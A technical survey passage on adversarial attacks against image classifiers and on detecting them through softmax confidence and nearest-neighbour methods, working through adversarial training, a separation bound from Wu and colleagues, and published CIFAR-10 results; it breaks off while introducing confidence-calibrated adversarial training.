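# Detecting adversarial inputs with model confidence and nearest neighbours

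## What adversarial inputs are and what a detector has to do

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. Typically, the input is a photograph, the alteration is too faint to see, and a neural network that labelled the original "cat" labels the altered copy "truck". Researchers have known of the effect in deep networks since 2013. Some have tried to train classifiers that keep their labels under such changes. Others leave the trained classifier (the base model) as it is and add a check for adversarial inputs. Some checks use the base model's confidence in its answer, and others compare the input with the most similar training examples.

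### Classifiers, confidence and small changes

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test set in this field, holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so each image is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The network computes a score for each class, the logit $Z(x)_i$, and a last step, the softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

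$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

If a classifier gives three classes logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax converts them to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier picks the first class, and its confidence is the largest of the three numbers, 0.67. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, call an input *p-confident* for a label if that label gets a probability of at least *p*. The softmax only rescales the logits, so 0.67 isn't necessarily the true chance that the answer is right. Whether high confidence goes with correct answers depends on how the network was trained.

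A "slight" change is usually defined by a norm, which measures the size of the change, and a limit on that norm, called the attack radius η (many papers write ε). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. A common ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Within that limit, an attacker could move one value halfway across its range, or move every value by a little over 2 steps.

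Neither norm matches what a person would notice, and real attackers don't have to keep their changes small under either one. Someone disguising malware can rewrite as much of the program as they like, as long as it still does harm. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this but defend the norms because they make claims precise enough to test, and because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against a freer attacker.

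### How an attacker finds one

A neural network is mostly differentiable, so an attacker who has its weights can compute which direction to change each pixel to increase the loss $L$, which measures how bad the network's answer is. The loss is typically the cross-entropy $-\log F(x)_y$, which grows as $F(x)_y$, the probability of the true label $y$, shrinks.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the attack radius of the original image and repeats one update:

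$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

The sign function moves each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then clips any value that differs from the original by more than η. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the general version, in which the steepest direction and the method of clipping depend on the norm.

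PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the most damage. The attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016) published in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label $t$. In its ℓ2 form it minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term keeps the altered image $x'$ close to the original. The second falls as the target label's logit rises relative to the highest other logit, and a binary search picks the smallest weight $c$ at which the attack works. κ is important for detectors because it sets how far the target must lead before the second term stops falling. At κ = 0 the target only has to overtake the other labels, while at κ = 5 it has to lead by 5 logits, which with two classes means a confidence above 99%. An attacker can therefore raise κ to make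 the model misclassify an image with high confidence, usually by changing the image somewhat more, and any detector that looks for low confidence has to account for this.

### Training against the attack

The best-tested remedy is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \eta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

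The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the perturbation δ that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights θ, but on the perturbed images. In practice, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch and then updates the weights on the result. PGD is not guaranteed to reach the inner maximum. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which is decent evidence that attacks using only gradients will not do much better.

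Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can check every perturbation by brute force for a large network, so accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound that a stronger attack may lower. In 2017, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The same architecture with ordinary training scored 95.2% on clean images.

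Robustness has improved a lot since then. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same standard set of attacks. At the same radius, the most robust listed model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy for a randomised model that never saw an adversarial input in training, but it used a variant of the attacks meant for randomised models, so the two robust accuracies are not directly comparable. In both cases, about one image in four is still misclassified under attack, so a detector could still help.

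### A classifier that may refuse

The cleanest definition of a detector comes from Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*: a detector is a classifier with one extra output, ⊥, which means "no answer". It succeeds on an image $x$ with true label $y$ if

$$f(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \in \{y, \bot\} \;\text{ for every } x' \text{ within } \eta \text{ of } x$$

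Robust accuracy with detection is the share of test images for which the detector labels the clean image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version.

An invented count shows how the different failures add up. Take 100 test images, a base model and a detector on top:

| What happens | Images | Success? |
|---|---|---|
| The base model mislabels the clean image (ordinary error) | 6 | No |
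| The base model is right, but the detector rejects the clean image (false alarm) | 5 | No |
| The detector accepts the clean image, but also accepts some altered version with a wrong label (missed attack) | 29 | No |
| The detector accepts the clean image, and labels correctly or rejects every altered version | 60 | Yes |

Robust accuracy with detection is 60%. Suppose that without the detector, the base model would keep its correct label under every allowed change for only 40 images, all of them among those 60. Its plain robust accuracy is then 40%, and the option to refuse adds the other 20 images. The detector also raises five false alarms, which cut accuracy on clean images from 94% to 89%.

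A detector that rejects every input scores zero under Tramèr's definition, because it never labels a clean image correctly. It would get a perfect score if a tester counted only missed attacks, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

The definition favours the defender by treating an attack as a failure if the system rejects the image. This is fair if a person can then look at the image, but less so if the system has to act at once.

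### Attacks that know about the detector

The 29 missed attacks in the table assume an attacker who looks for the detector's weaknesses. A tester might instead run PGD on the base model alone, make one altered copy of each image, and pass the copies to the detector. Of the 89 clean images that the detector handled correctly, 49 have an altered version that fools the base model. If the detector rejects 45 of these 49 copies, the tester will report a robust accuracy with detection of 85%, but the true figure is still 60%. The tester used a fixed attack, which is designed without regard to the defence, while the definition covers every altered version, including those that fool both the base model and the detector. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence to find the versions that fool both.

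In practice, a detector can catch nearly all attacks made without knowledge of it and still fail against attacks that target it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detection methods and defeated all of them with targeted attacks. One method retrained the network with an additional "adversarial" class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it flagged 98.5% of attacks made without knowledge of it. Attacks aimed directly at the retrained network succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew only from 2.05 to 2.26 in ℓ2 distance.

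Attacks can also fool a detector that uses confidence, at least on an ordinary base model. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, set a confidence threshold on CIFAR-10 that rejected about 5% of clean images, then ran an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 designed to produce both a wrong label and high confidence. The detector accepted 99.4% of the successful attacks, and the altered images nearly always had higher confidence than the clean ones. The paper's proposed verifier, a second network trained on attacks aimed at itself, did better, accepting 57% of the attacks against it. But this improvement almost disappeared under an ℓ2 attack of radius 3.0, where the verifier accepted 96%.

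Adaptive attacks normally assume white-box access, meaning the attacker has the architecture, the weights and the details of the detector. A black-box attacker has less, and may only be able to submit images and read the labels. The white-box assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender small secrets that, like a cryptographic key, are easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying, such as fresh random numbers at each prediction.

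PGD needs useful gradients, so a defence can make even an informed attack fail by spoiling the gradients, without removing a single adversarial input. This is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on it. Some contained a step with no usable derivative, so the attackers ran the defence unchanged but used a smooth approximation of that step when computing gradients. Others were randomised, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many draws. These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the last one partly. Signs of gradient masking include a one-step attack beating a many-step one, a black-box attack beating a white-box one, and an attacker with no limit on the change still failing on some images.

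Both kinds of detector are prone to unusable gradients. A method that looks up the nearest stored examples makes a discrete choice, which has no smooth derivative. A method that searches for a better point before classifying runs an optimisation loop inside the defence, and Athalye and colleagues list such loops among the causes of unusable gradients. A defence may still fail even if its authors have tested it with an adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen published defences they examined, nearly all of which had been tested this way, mostly by choosing a simpler and better-targeted loss.

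### Two kinds of neighbour

The word "neighbour" has two meanings in this literature. A *near neighbour* is any point in input space close to the received input, whether or not it is a real image. For example, adding 1 to the red value of one pixel in a photograph produces a near neighbour of that photograph. A *training neighbour* is a stored training example whose pixels, or whose internal features in the network, are close to those of the received input. If the input is a photograph of a cat, a training neighbour may be a photograph of a different cat in a different room, thousands of changes of 1 to a pixel value away.

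The 2018 method Highly Confident Near Neighbor (HCNN), from Wu and colleagues, uses only near neighbours. It searches a small ball around the received input for a point where the base model is more confident, without using the training data. Deep k-nearest neighbours uses training neighbours, checking whether the stored examples with the most similar internal features have the label that the network predicts. Local intrinsic dimensionality also uses training neighbours, computing a score from an input's distances to them. Features matter because a change that is tiny in pixels can still leave an abnormal pattern deep in the network, a premise stated in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026).

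The manifold assumption motivates both confidence-based and nearest-neighbour detection. Nearly every possible setting of an image's 3,072 numbers looks like static, and the assumption is that natural images lie on or near thin, curved surfaces (manifolds) of far fewer dimensions, with a separate surface for each class. Wu and colleagues reason that a good model should be confident near these surfaces and unsure away from them. On this view, an adversarial input is a natural image that the attacker has pushed off its surface into the space between. A defender can try to move it back, using the model's confidence as a guide to where the surface lies, or can treat the training examples as known points on the surfaces and check which of them the input resembles.

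Defences based on this picture have failed before, although it is plausible. The earlier PixelDefend used a generative model of images to move each input towards a more probable image nearby before classifying it. Its claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 (roughly 8/255), which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%. Defense-GAN projects each handwritten digit onto the closest image its generator can produce. The same researchers found adversarial inputs that the generator itself can produce, so even a perfect projection would leave them unchanged.

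## Why adversarial training makes confidence a sign of correctness

Ordinary networks are often almost certain about adversarial inputs, although the manifold picture suggests that a good model should be unsure about them. Wu and colleagues argued that adversarially trained networks should be confidently wrong less often, and their argument doesn't depend on the manifold assumption. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point near each image. A confident mistake has a very high loss, so a network with a low worst-case loss can't have confident mistakes near many images. Mądry and colleagues had already noted that no allowed attack can succeed if the worst-case loss is almost zero. Their CIFAR-10 model's loss was far above that, so we still need to know what a moderately low loss implies.

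### Keeping confident predictions apart

Take a natural image $x$ with true label $y$, drawn from the distribution $D$ of images that the model will meet. Call the image *bad* if, somewhere within a distance δ of it, the model gives a wrong label a probability of at least $p$. A model has (p, q, δ)-separation if at most a fraction $q$ of images are bad:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\exists\, y' \neq y,\; \exists\, x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \delta : \; F(x')_{y'} \ge p\,\big] \le q$$

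Here $d$ is any measure of distance, such as the ℓ∞ norm of the difference, and δ is the separation radius. (In the formula for adversarial training, δ was the perturbation itself.) A model with (0.9, 0.05, 8/255)-separation can make mistakes with confidence of at least 0.9 near at most 5% of images. Near the other 95%, it can still make mistakes, but only with confidence below 0.9. The property is harder to satisfy when $p$ or $q$ is low or δ is large.

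The name comes from the separation this implies between classes. If hardly any cat photographs have a nearby input that the model confidently labels "dog", and hardly any dog photographs have one that it confidently labels "cat", then the regions where the model is confident of each label must lie apart. The definition covers only inputs near natural images, so it doesn't constrain what the model does with static.

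### The proof

Let κ(x, y) be the highest cross-entropy loss within δ of an image, and let ρ be the average of κ over $D$. Adversarial training tries to minimise ρ. All logarithms are natural.

If an image is bad, then at some nearby point $x'$ the model gives a wrong label a probability of at least $p$. The probabilities sum to one, so the true label gets at most $1-p$, and the loss at $x'$ is at least $-\log(1-p)$. The worst-case loss κ is therefore also at least $-\log(1-p)$.

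The rest is Markov's inequality: if a quantity is never negative and has an average of $m$, it can reach $a$ or more in at most a fraction $m/a$ of cases, because a larger fraction would push the average above $m$. Applied to κ, this gives

$$\Pr[\text{bad}] \;\le\; \Pr\big[\kappa \ge -\log(1-p)\big] \;\le\; \frac{\rho}{-\log(1-p)}$$

As $p$ approaches 1, the denominator grows without limit and the bound falls to zero.

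The same steps also bound mistakes of any confidence. If the model mislabels $x'$, some other label is at least as probable as the true one, so the true label has probability at most 1/2. The loss is then at least log 2, about 0.69, so the share of images with any wrong prediction nearby is at most ρ/log 2.

| Average worst-case loss ρ | Any wrong prediction | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
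| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 2.16 (no limit) | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

At ρ = 0.5, an attacker might be able to change the model's label for 72% of images, but could make the model at least 99% confident in the new label for at most 11%. This gap is the basis for using confidence as a test of correctness. If a defender rejects every prediction with confidence below 0.99, the attack could succeed on no more than those 11%.

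The guarantee is much weaker at a loss of ρ = 1.5. For comparison, a model that gives all ten CIFAR-10 classes equal probability has a loss of log 10, or 2.30. The bound on wrong predictions is now 2.16, which is uninformative because a fraction can't exceed 1, and as many as 65% of images could have a 90%-confident mistake nearby. To lower the bound on confident mistakes to 0.22 again, the defender has to raise the threshold from 0.9 to 0.999. In general, if the loss triples, the defender has to cube $1-p$, where $p$ is the threshold, to keep the same bound.

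Wu and colleagues also showed that the bound on wrong predictions of any confidence is tight, meaning that no better general bound can be derived from ρ alone. With ρ = 0.5, for example, a model could narrowly misclassify some point near each of about 72% of images and have zero worst-case loss on the rest.

A similar argument works for any loss that falls as the probability of the true label rises, but the bound depends on the loss. With the squared loss $(1-F(x)_y)^2$, a $p$-confident mistake has a loss of at least $p^2$, so the bound is ρ/p², where ρ is now the average worst-case squared loss. As $p$ approaches 1, this bound falls only to ρ, because the squared loss never exceeds 1. Raising the confidence of a mistake from 90% to 99% increases its minimum squared loss only from 0.81 to 0.98, while its minimum cross-entropy loss doubles from 2.30 to 4.61.

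Ordinary training corresponds to δ = 0. The proof still holds, but it limits confident mistakes only on the natural images themselves. A model trained this way can have a very low loss on every natural image and still make a confident mistake on an input very close to each one.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof limits confident wrong predictions but does not show that correct predictions are confident. For example, a model could give the true label a probability of 0.61 at every point near every image. It would never be wrong, and its ρ would be −log 0.61, or about 0.5, but a defender who rejects predictions with confidence below 0.9 would reject every image.

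*Temperature scaling* is an easy way to build such a model. It divides all logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax, which lowers every confidence if $T$ is above 1, without changing any predicted label. With a large enough $T$, no prediction reaches 0.9, and the model has perfect separation at that level. So good separation is only useful if plenty of clean images stay above the same threshold.

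A second gap is in the estimate of ρ. The proof needs the true worst-case loss, which PGD may miss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist despite their many restarts. If they do, the true ρ is higher than the estimate, and a limit computed from the estimate may be false. ρ is also an average over all images that the model might meet, while training uses a finite set, so a low loss on the training images does not guarantee a low ρ.

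The guarantee also does not extend beyond δ. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that confidence can be badly misleading further out. The theorem covers networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and the logits are linear functions of the input within each one. When almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually enters an unbounded region and never leaves. From then on, the lead of one logit over the others grows in proportion to α, and the confidence approaches 1.

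The theorem needs only a mild condition on the weights, which Hein and colleagues expect any normally trained network to meet, so there is no obvious reason adversarially trained networks would be exempt. The theorem doesn't directly apply to real images, which can't be scaled up indefinitely because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. But Hein and colleagues found high confidence on valid images as well. They scaled random noise until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1, and then moved the results back into the valid range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them. High confidence is therefore some evidence of a correct label for an input known to lie near a natural image, but very little evidence for an arbitrary input.

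### The test on 300 images

Wu and colleagues measured separation on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues and on an ordinarily trained version. They attacked 300 randomly chosen test images with a modified Carlini–Wagner attack, aiming for a wrong label with a confidence of at least 0.9 within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.030. The attack succeeded on 277 images for the ordinary network and on 26 for the adversarially trained one.

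The second figure, 8.7%, is much lower than that network's overall error rate under attack. PGD at about the same radius reduced its accuracy to 45.8%, so at least 54.2% of test images had a wrong prediction nearby. Most of these mistakes seem to be unconfident, as the analysis predicts. As a rough check on the bound, if 54.2% of images have a worst-case loss of at least 0.69, then ρ is at least 0.38 and the bound on 0.9-confident mistakes is at least 16%. That is nearly twice the rate the attack found, so the bound is rather loose for this network.

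To get from 300 images to a statement about all images, Wu and colleagues used Chebyshev's inequality. For $t$ images drawn independently, the probability that the observed fraction is off by ε or more is at most $1/(4\varepsilon^2 t)$. With ε = 0.1 and $t$ = 300 this is 1/12, or about 8%. So with a probability of at least 90%, the true fraction lies within 0.1 of the observed one:

- For the adversarially trained network, 26/300 + 0.1 = 14/75, or about 0.187. The paper gives this as an upper limit on the share of bad images.
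- For the ordinary network, 277/300 − 0.1 = 247/300, or about 0.823. The paper gives this as a lower limit.

The lower limit is sound because each of the 277 successes is a confident mistake that anyone can check. If the attack missed others, the true share is higher.

The upper limit is unreliable because Chebyshev's inequality allows for an unlucky choice of images but not for a failed search. An image on which the attack failed may still have a confident mistake nearby, yet the paper counts it as good. If the attack missed a third of the bad images, for example, there were really 39 of them, and the limit should have been 0.23. The limit of 14/75 therefore applies only to the share of images on which this particular attack succeeds. A smaller problem is that the paper states both limits for a radius of 8/255, about 0.0314, which is slightly larger than the one it searched. The lower limit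 still holds, because any mistake in the smaller ball is also in the larger one.

The comparison between the two networks is much more reliable than the upper limit, because the attack would have had to miss about 250 images to account for the difference between them.

A real upper limit requires a proof about the network rather than a search. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) uses networks whose design guarantees a Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that changing the input by an ℓ2 distance $d$ changes the logits by at most $Ld$. The gap between two logits can then change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,Ld$, so if the true label leads by a margin $M$, no change smaller than $M/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can alter the label. A confident mistake requires a larger change. For a wrong label to reach 90%, it has to lead the true label by at least log 9, or 2.2 logits, so the change has to be at least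 $(M + 2.2)/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$. With $M$ = 2 and $L$ = 1, these two bounds are 1.4 and 3.0.

A low $L$ makes a network robust but tends to reduce its accuracy. Chiron and colleagues found that it also leaves the network under-confident, because the logits can't change fast enough to differ sharply between nearby images of different classes. *CalCErt* (2026) uses Lipschitz limits in medical image classification to bound how far confidence can drift from accuracy under attack, and describes this as a first step for that field.

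### Later evidence on robust and ordinary models

Measurements since 2018 have consistently shown that ordinary training leaves confidence almost useless for detecting gradient attacks. Hein and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, about three times the usual limit. Its mean confidence was 0.949 on clean test images and 1.000 on the attacked ones. The AUROC here is the probability that a random clean image gets a higher confidence than a random attacked one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.034, which means the attacked image almost always got the higher confidence.

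They then tried to remove the over-confidence by training on noise. For each noise image, PGD searched for the nearby point where the network was most confident, and the training lowered the confidence there. The resulting CIFAR-10 network had a suitably low mean confidence of 0.112 on attacked noise, but its mean confidence on attacked photographs was still 0.633, and the AUROC was 0.512. The method did better on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, where it raised the AUROC from 0.004 to 0.778. Low confidence around noise evidently carries over only partly to the area around real images, where adversarial training searches for its worst-case points.

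*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) is the largest direct comparison. It compares 71 robust models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same architectures. The robust CIFAR-10 models were generally less confident in all their predictions, right or wrong. Under PGD attacks, the ordinary models were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right, while the robust models' confidence still separated correct from incorrect predictions. We would expect this pattern from Wu and colleagues' analysis.

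The paper also compares calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For CIFAR-10, Grabinski and colleagues report these means:

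| Models | Clean images | PGD | Square attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Robust | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The first figure can't be an ordinary average gap, because a model that is confident throughout and right on about 95% of clean images can be over-confident by only about 0.05 on average. The paper's formula includes an exponent that can give extra weight to the worst groups, which may explain the larger figure. I would trust the direction of the table's result more than the size of the gap.

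The Square attack in the last column is a black-box attack that changes the image at random until the label flips. Under this attack, confidence detected wrong predictions almost as well in ordinary models as in robust ones. Grabinski and colleagues take this as a sign that robust models have overfitted to the gradient attacks used in their training. A simpler explanation may be that an attack that stops at the first wrong label leaves the image close to the boundary between two classes, where any model tends to be unsure. Neither attack in the study looked specifically for the most confident mistake, so confidence would probably do worse against an adaptive attack.

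Adversarial training does not reliably improve calibration on clean images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured 326 models on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. It reproduced the 2022 study's result with similar network types, finding a mean ECE of 0.27 for ordinary models and 0.09 for robust ones. But in a more varied set of 11 pairs, the adversarially trained models had a slightly higher calibration error on a combined measure, 0.0068 against 0.0056. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a difference that large more than one time in ten. Across all 326 models, there was no significant correlation between robustness and calibration.

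This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns the worst point near an image rather than the image itself. Calibration and robustness can also vary independently. Temperature scaling changes a model's calibration without changing its predicted labels, so it leaves robustness unchanged, as Chiron and colleagues point out. ECE also doesn't distinguish over-confidence, which lets attacks past a detector, from under-confidence, which causes false alarms. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) criticises training methods that lower confidence on adversarial inputs for concentrating on over-confidence and often neglecting under-confidence.

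A detector depends more on whether wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones while the model is under attack. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) tested this for six existing forms of adversarial training, using the same architectures and data for each. Its main score averages the risk of accepting a wrong answer over all possible confidence thresholds, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10 with basic data augmentation, a popular variant called TRADES had a robust accuracy of 52.9%, against 51.6% for standard adversarial training, but its score under attack was worse, at 12.8 against 12.3. Making fewer errors should by itself improve the score, so TRADES must have been worse at giving its errors lower confidence than its correct answers.

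Many of the errors were also made with enough confidence to be accepted. In one set of tests on attacked CIFAR-10 images, Sournac and colleagues found that three of the strongest existing methods could accept only 26%, 23% and 18% of the images when the permitted risk of error was set at 5%. Adversarial training had made confidence informative, but a system held to that risk would still reject about three quarters of the images.

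Sournac and colleagues propose training the network's uncertainty directly. Their network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, adds 1 to each amount, and divides by the total to get probabilities. With three classes, evidence of 18, 0 and 0 gives the first class a probability of 0.90, while evidence of 1, 0 and 0 gives it only 0.50. During training, the attack looks for the change that most distorts these amounts on a logarithmic scale, and the network learns to keep them stable. This raised average accuracy over clean and attacked images from 70.3% for the best existing trade-off to 71.8%, and improved the average score from 7.7 to 6.5 (lower is better). The final tests used standard attacks, which only try to change the label. An attack that also tried to increase the evidence for the wrong answer might succeed more often.

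## Rejecting inputs the model is unsure about

The simplest way to use confidence is to withhold the answer when confidence is low. The defender picks a threshold *p*. If the base model's confidence is at least *p*, the system returns the model's label; otherwise, it returns ⊥. The rule needs no second network or extra training.

Rejecting inputs when the model is unsure is well justified when nobody is attacking. Suppose that a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of *c*, and the model's top label is right with probability *P*. Answering then has an expected loss of 1 − *P*, so rejecting is better whenever *P* is below 1 − *c*. If *c* is 0.1, for example, the threshold should be 0.9. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) notes that this kind of confidence-based rule is optimal for a defender who knows the data distribution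 exactly. A real defender has only the softmax output in place of *P*, and an attacker looks for inputs where the two differ most, so experiments are needed to find out how well the rule works under attack.

### The threshold under attack

Wu and colleagues tested the rule on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues. They drew 1,000 test images that the network labels correctly. For each image, they ran PGD against each of the nine wrong labels, with 10 random starts and 100 steps, to maximize the network's confidence in that label. They kept the most confident wrong prediction. This attack is adaptive because it looks for confident mistakes, which get past a confidence threshold.

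| Attack radius (ℓ∞) | Threshold *p* | Wrong, no rejection | Wrong and accepted | Natural images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.90 | 11% | 2.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.010 | 0.95 | 11% | 1.1% | 82.5% |
| 0.010 | 0.99 | 11% | 0.0% | 72.6% |
| 0.015 | 0.90 | 14% | 5.4% | 89.6% |
| 0.015 | 0.95 | 14% | 2.9% | 85.6% |
| 0.015 | 0.99 | 14% | 0.3% | 75.9% |
| 0.020 | 0.90 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.020 | 0.95 | 21.7% | 9% | 85.7% |
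| 0.020 | 0.99 | 21.7% | 3.8% | 75.4% |
| 0.030 | 0.90 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 90.0% |
| 0.030 | 0.95 | 34.7% | 26.8% | 86.0% |
| 0.030 | 0.99 | 34.7% | 16.0% | 76.5% |

At a radius of 0.010, rejecting inputs with confidence below 0.99 stopped every attack, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the natural images. At 0.030, close to the radius used in the network's training, the same threshold stopped only about half of the attacks. It barely helped on an ordinarily trained network, where the attack found wrong predictions for 99.3% of images at a radius of 0.010, and 98.9% still had one that passed the threshold.

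The share of natural images kept shouldn't depend on the attack radius, since the attack doesn't change those images. Yet at *p* = 0.90 it varies from 86.7% to 90.0%. Wu and colleagues seem to have drawn a new sample for each radius, so small differences between radii mean little.

The last rows also contradict the paper's Carlini–Wagner test on 300 images, which gave an upper limit of 18.7% on the share of images with a 90%-confident mistake nearby. At the same radius and confidence, PGD found such mistakes near 29.7% of the correctly labelled images. The network labels 87.3% of clean images correctly, so at least 26% of all images have such a mistake nearby. The Carlini–Wagner attack must have missed about two thirds of these images.

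Even the PGD attack wasn't exhaustive. At a slightly larger radius, 8/255, Mądry and colleagues changed the label of about 48% of the images that the network had got right, compared with 34.7% here. The attack here may have missed mostly low-confidence mistakes, which the threshold would reject anyway, but the error rates in the table are lower bounds.

### Counting rejected natural images as errors

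Under Tramèr's definition, a detector also fails on an image if it rejects the clean version. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) counts abstentions in the same way. Subtracting the "wrong and accepted" column from the "kept" column gives a lower limit on robust accuracy with detection for these images. For example, at a radius of 0.010 and *p* = 0.90, this limit is 86.7 − 2.2 = 84.5%.

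The true figure may be higher, because the subtraction counts an image twice if the rule both rejects its clean version and accepts an altered version with a wrong label. Subtracting only the larger group of failures gives an upper limit, which assumes that the two groups overlap as much as possible. For each radius, the next table uses the threshold with the best lower limit.

| Attack radius | Threshold *p* | Robust accuracy, no rejection | With rejection, lower limit | With rejection, upper limit |
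|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.90 | 89.0% | 84.5% | 86.7% |
| 0.015 | 0.90 | 86.0% | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| 0.020 | 0.95 | 78.3% | 76.7% | 85.7% |
| 0.030 | 0.99 | 65.3% | 60.5% | 76.5% |

At radius 0.010, the rule certainly makes things worse by this measure, because it keeps at most 86.7% of the clean images, whereas 89% survive the attack without rejection. At the other radii, the published figures are consistent with either a gain or a loss. Some overlap is likely, because an image the network is already unsure about is probably easier to attack, so the true values should lie above the lower limits.

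The recount gives a needless rejection the same weight as a wrong label, though it is often less harmful. At 0.010 and *p* = 0.90, the rule removes 8.8 percentage points of wrong predictions and rejects 13.3% of clean images, so it is worth using if a needless rejection is less than 0.66 (8.8/13.3) times as bad as a wrong label. The same calculation gives thresholds of 0.89 at 0.020 (*p* = 0.95) and 0.80 at 0.030 (*p* = 0.99). Any overlap would raise these thresholds.

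These figures also apply only when every image is under attack. If only one input in 100 is attacked, the rule at 0.030 and *p* = 0.99 rejects about 23 of the other 99 and prevents 0.19 wrong predictions on average. That is roughly 125 needless rejections for each attack stopped. In practice the rule would also catch some of the network's ordinary mistakes, which the experiment excluded by using only images the network labelled correctly.

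*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a rejection with a significant downside, in which a self-driving car rejects a speed-limit sign and then needs a person to set the speed.

### Training for low confidence outside a trusted region

Wu and colleagues blamed the poor results at 0.030 on the way the network had been trained. They suspected that gradient descent can't search such a large ball properly, and argued that correct labels throughout it are "too much to hope for" because it contains images close to random noise. They proposed requiring correct labels only within a small trusted region, for example of radius 0.01, and training for low confidence outside it.

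The argument about noise is less convincing now. Changing every pixel value by 8 out of 255 leaves a photograph easy to recognise, and the best model on RobustBench now has a robust accuracy of 75% at about this radius. But low confidence away from natural images could still help a detector, and other researchers have trained models to have it.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, came closest to the proposal. Their method, CCAT, changes two parts of adversarial training. The attack looks for the highest confidence in any wrong label, instead of the lowest confidence in the true one. The network then learns a target that depends on the size of the change Δ that the attack made:

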